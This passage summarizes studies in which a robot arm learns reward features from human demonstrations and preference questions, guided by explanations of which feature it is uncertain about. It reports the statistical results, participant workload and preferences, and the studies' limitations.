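In the study with a real Franka arm, new demonstrations helped only when the robot named a feature. That result depends on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, for example, it assumed that people had concentrated on the laptop and mostly ignored everything else, so it gave the laptop a high β and the other features a low one. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as demonstrations that people gave without an explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

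The robot's explanation helped mainly because it let the robot know what people were attending to. There is little evidence that it made the demonstrations more informative. When the robot explained its request, people reported concentrating on the named feature, and the features it hadn't named varied more between participants than when it asked without explaining. In the task about distance from a person, the spread in laptop distance was more than three times as large.

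People also misread the robot's explanations, which named a feature but not what kind of demonstration the robot needed. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants moved the gripper as far from the laptop as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and kept the gripper closer to the laptop than they had without the explanation.

The explanations did not significantly reduce participants' workload (p = 0.480). Of the 12 participants, five preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its planned motion, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told everyone in advance which four features mattered. The study's design prevented the robot from naming the wrong feature. If it had done so, the weighting would have discounted the features people had tried to teach.

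### Asking people to choose

*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two motions. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts over on the under-taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Each question is then likely to compare motions that differ in an under-taught feature. In simulation, the resulting behaviour earned 13.0 percent more reward after five questions than with standard preference questions, and 11.3 percent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one scene.

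In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and an explanation of what to look for each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they helped more than either did alone. Participants rated answering questions as much less physically demanding (3.8 out of 100 on average) than participants in the Franka study had rated guiding the arm (31.7). But the researchers again gave the robot the correct list of under-taught features. In simulation, where the robot had to work out the list itself, it sometimes flagged a feature that people had taught well, discarded what it had learned about that feature, and performed worse until the answers made up for the loss.

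Explanations could also narrow people's attention too much. In simulations with one under-taught feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person judged only the feature the robot had named, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest.
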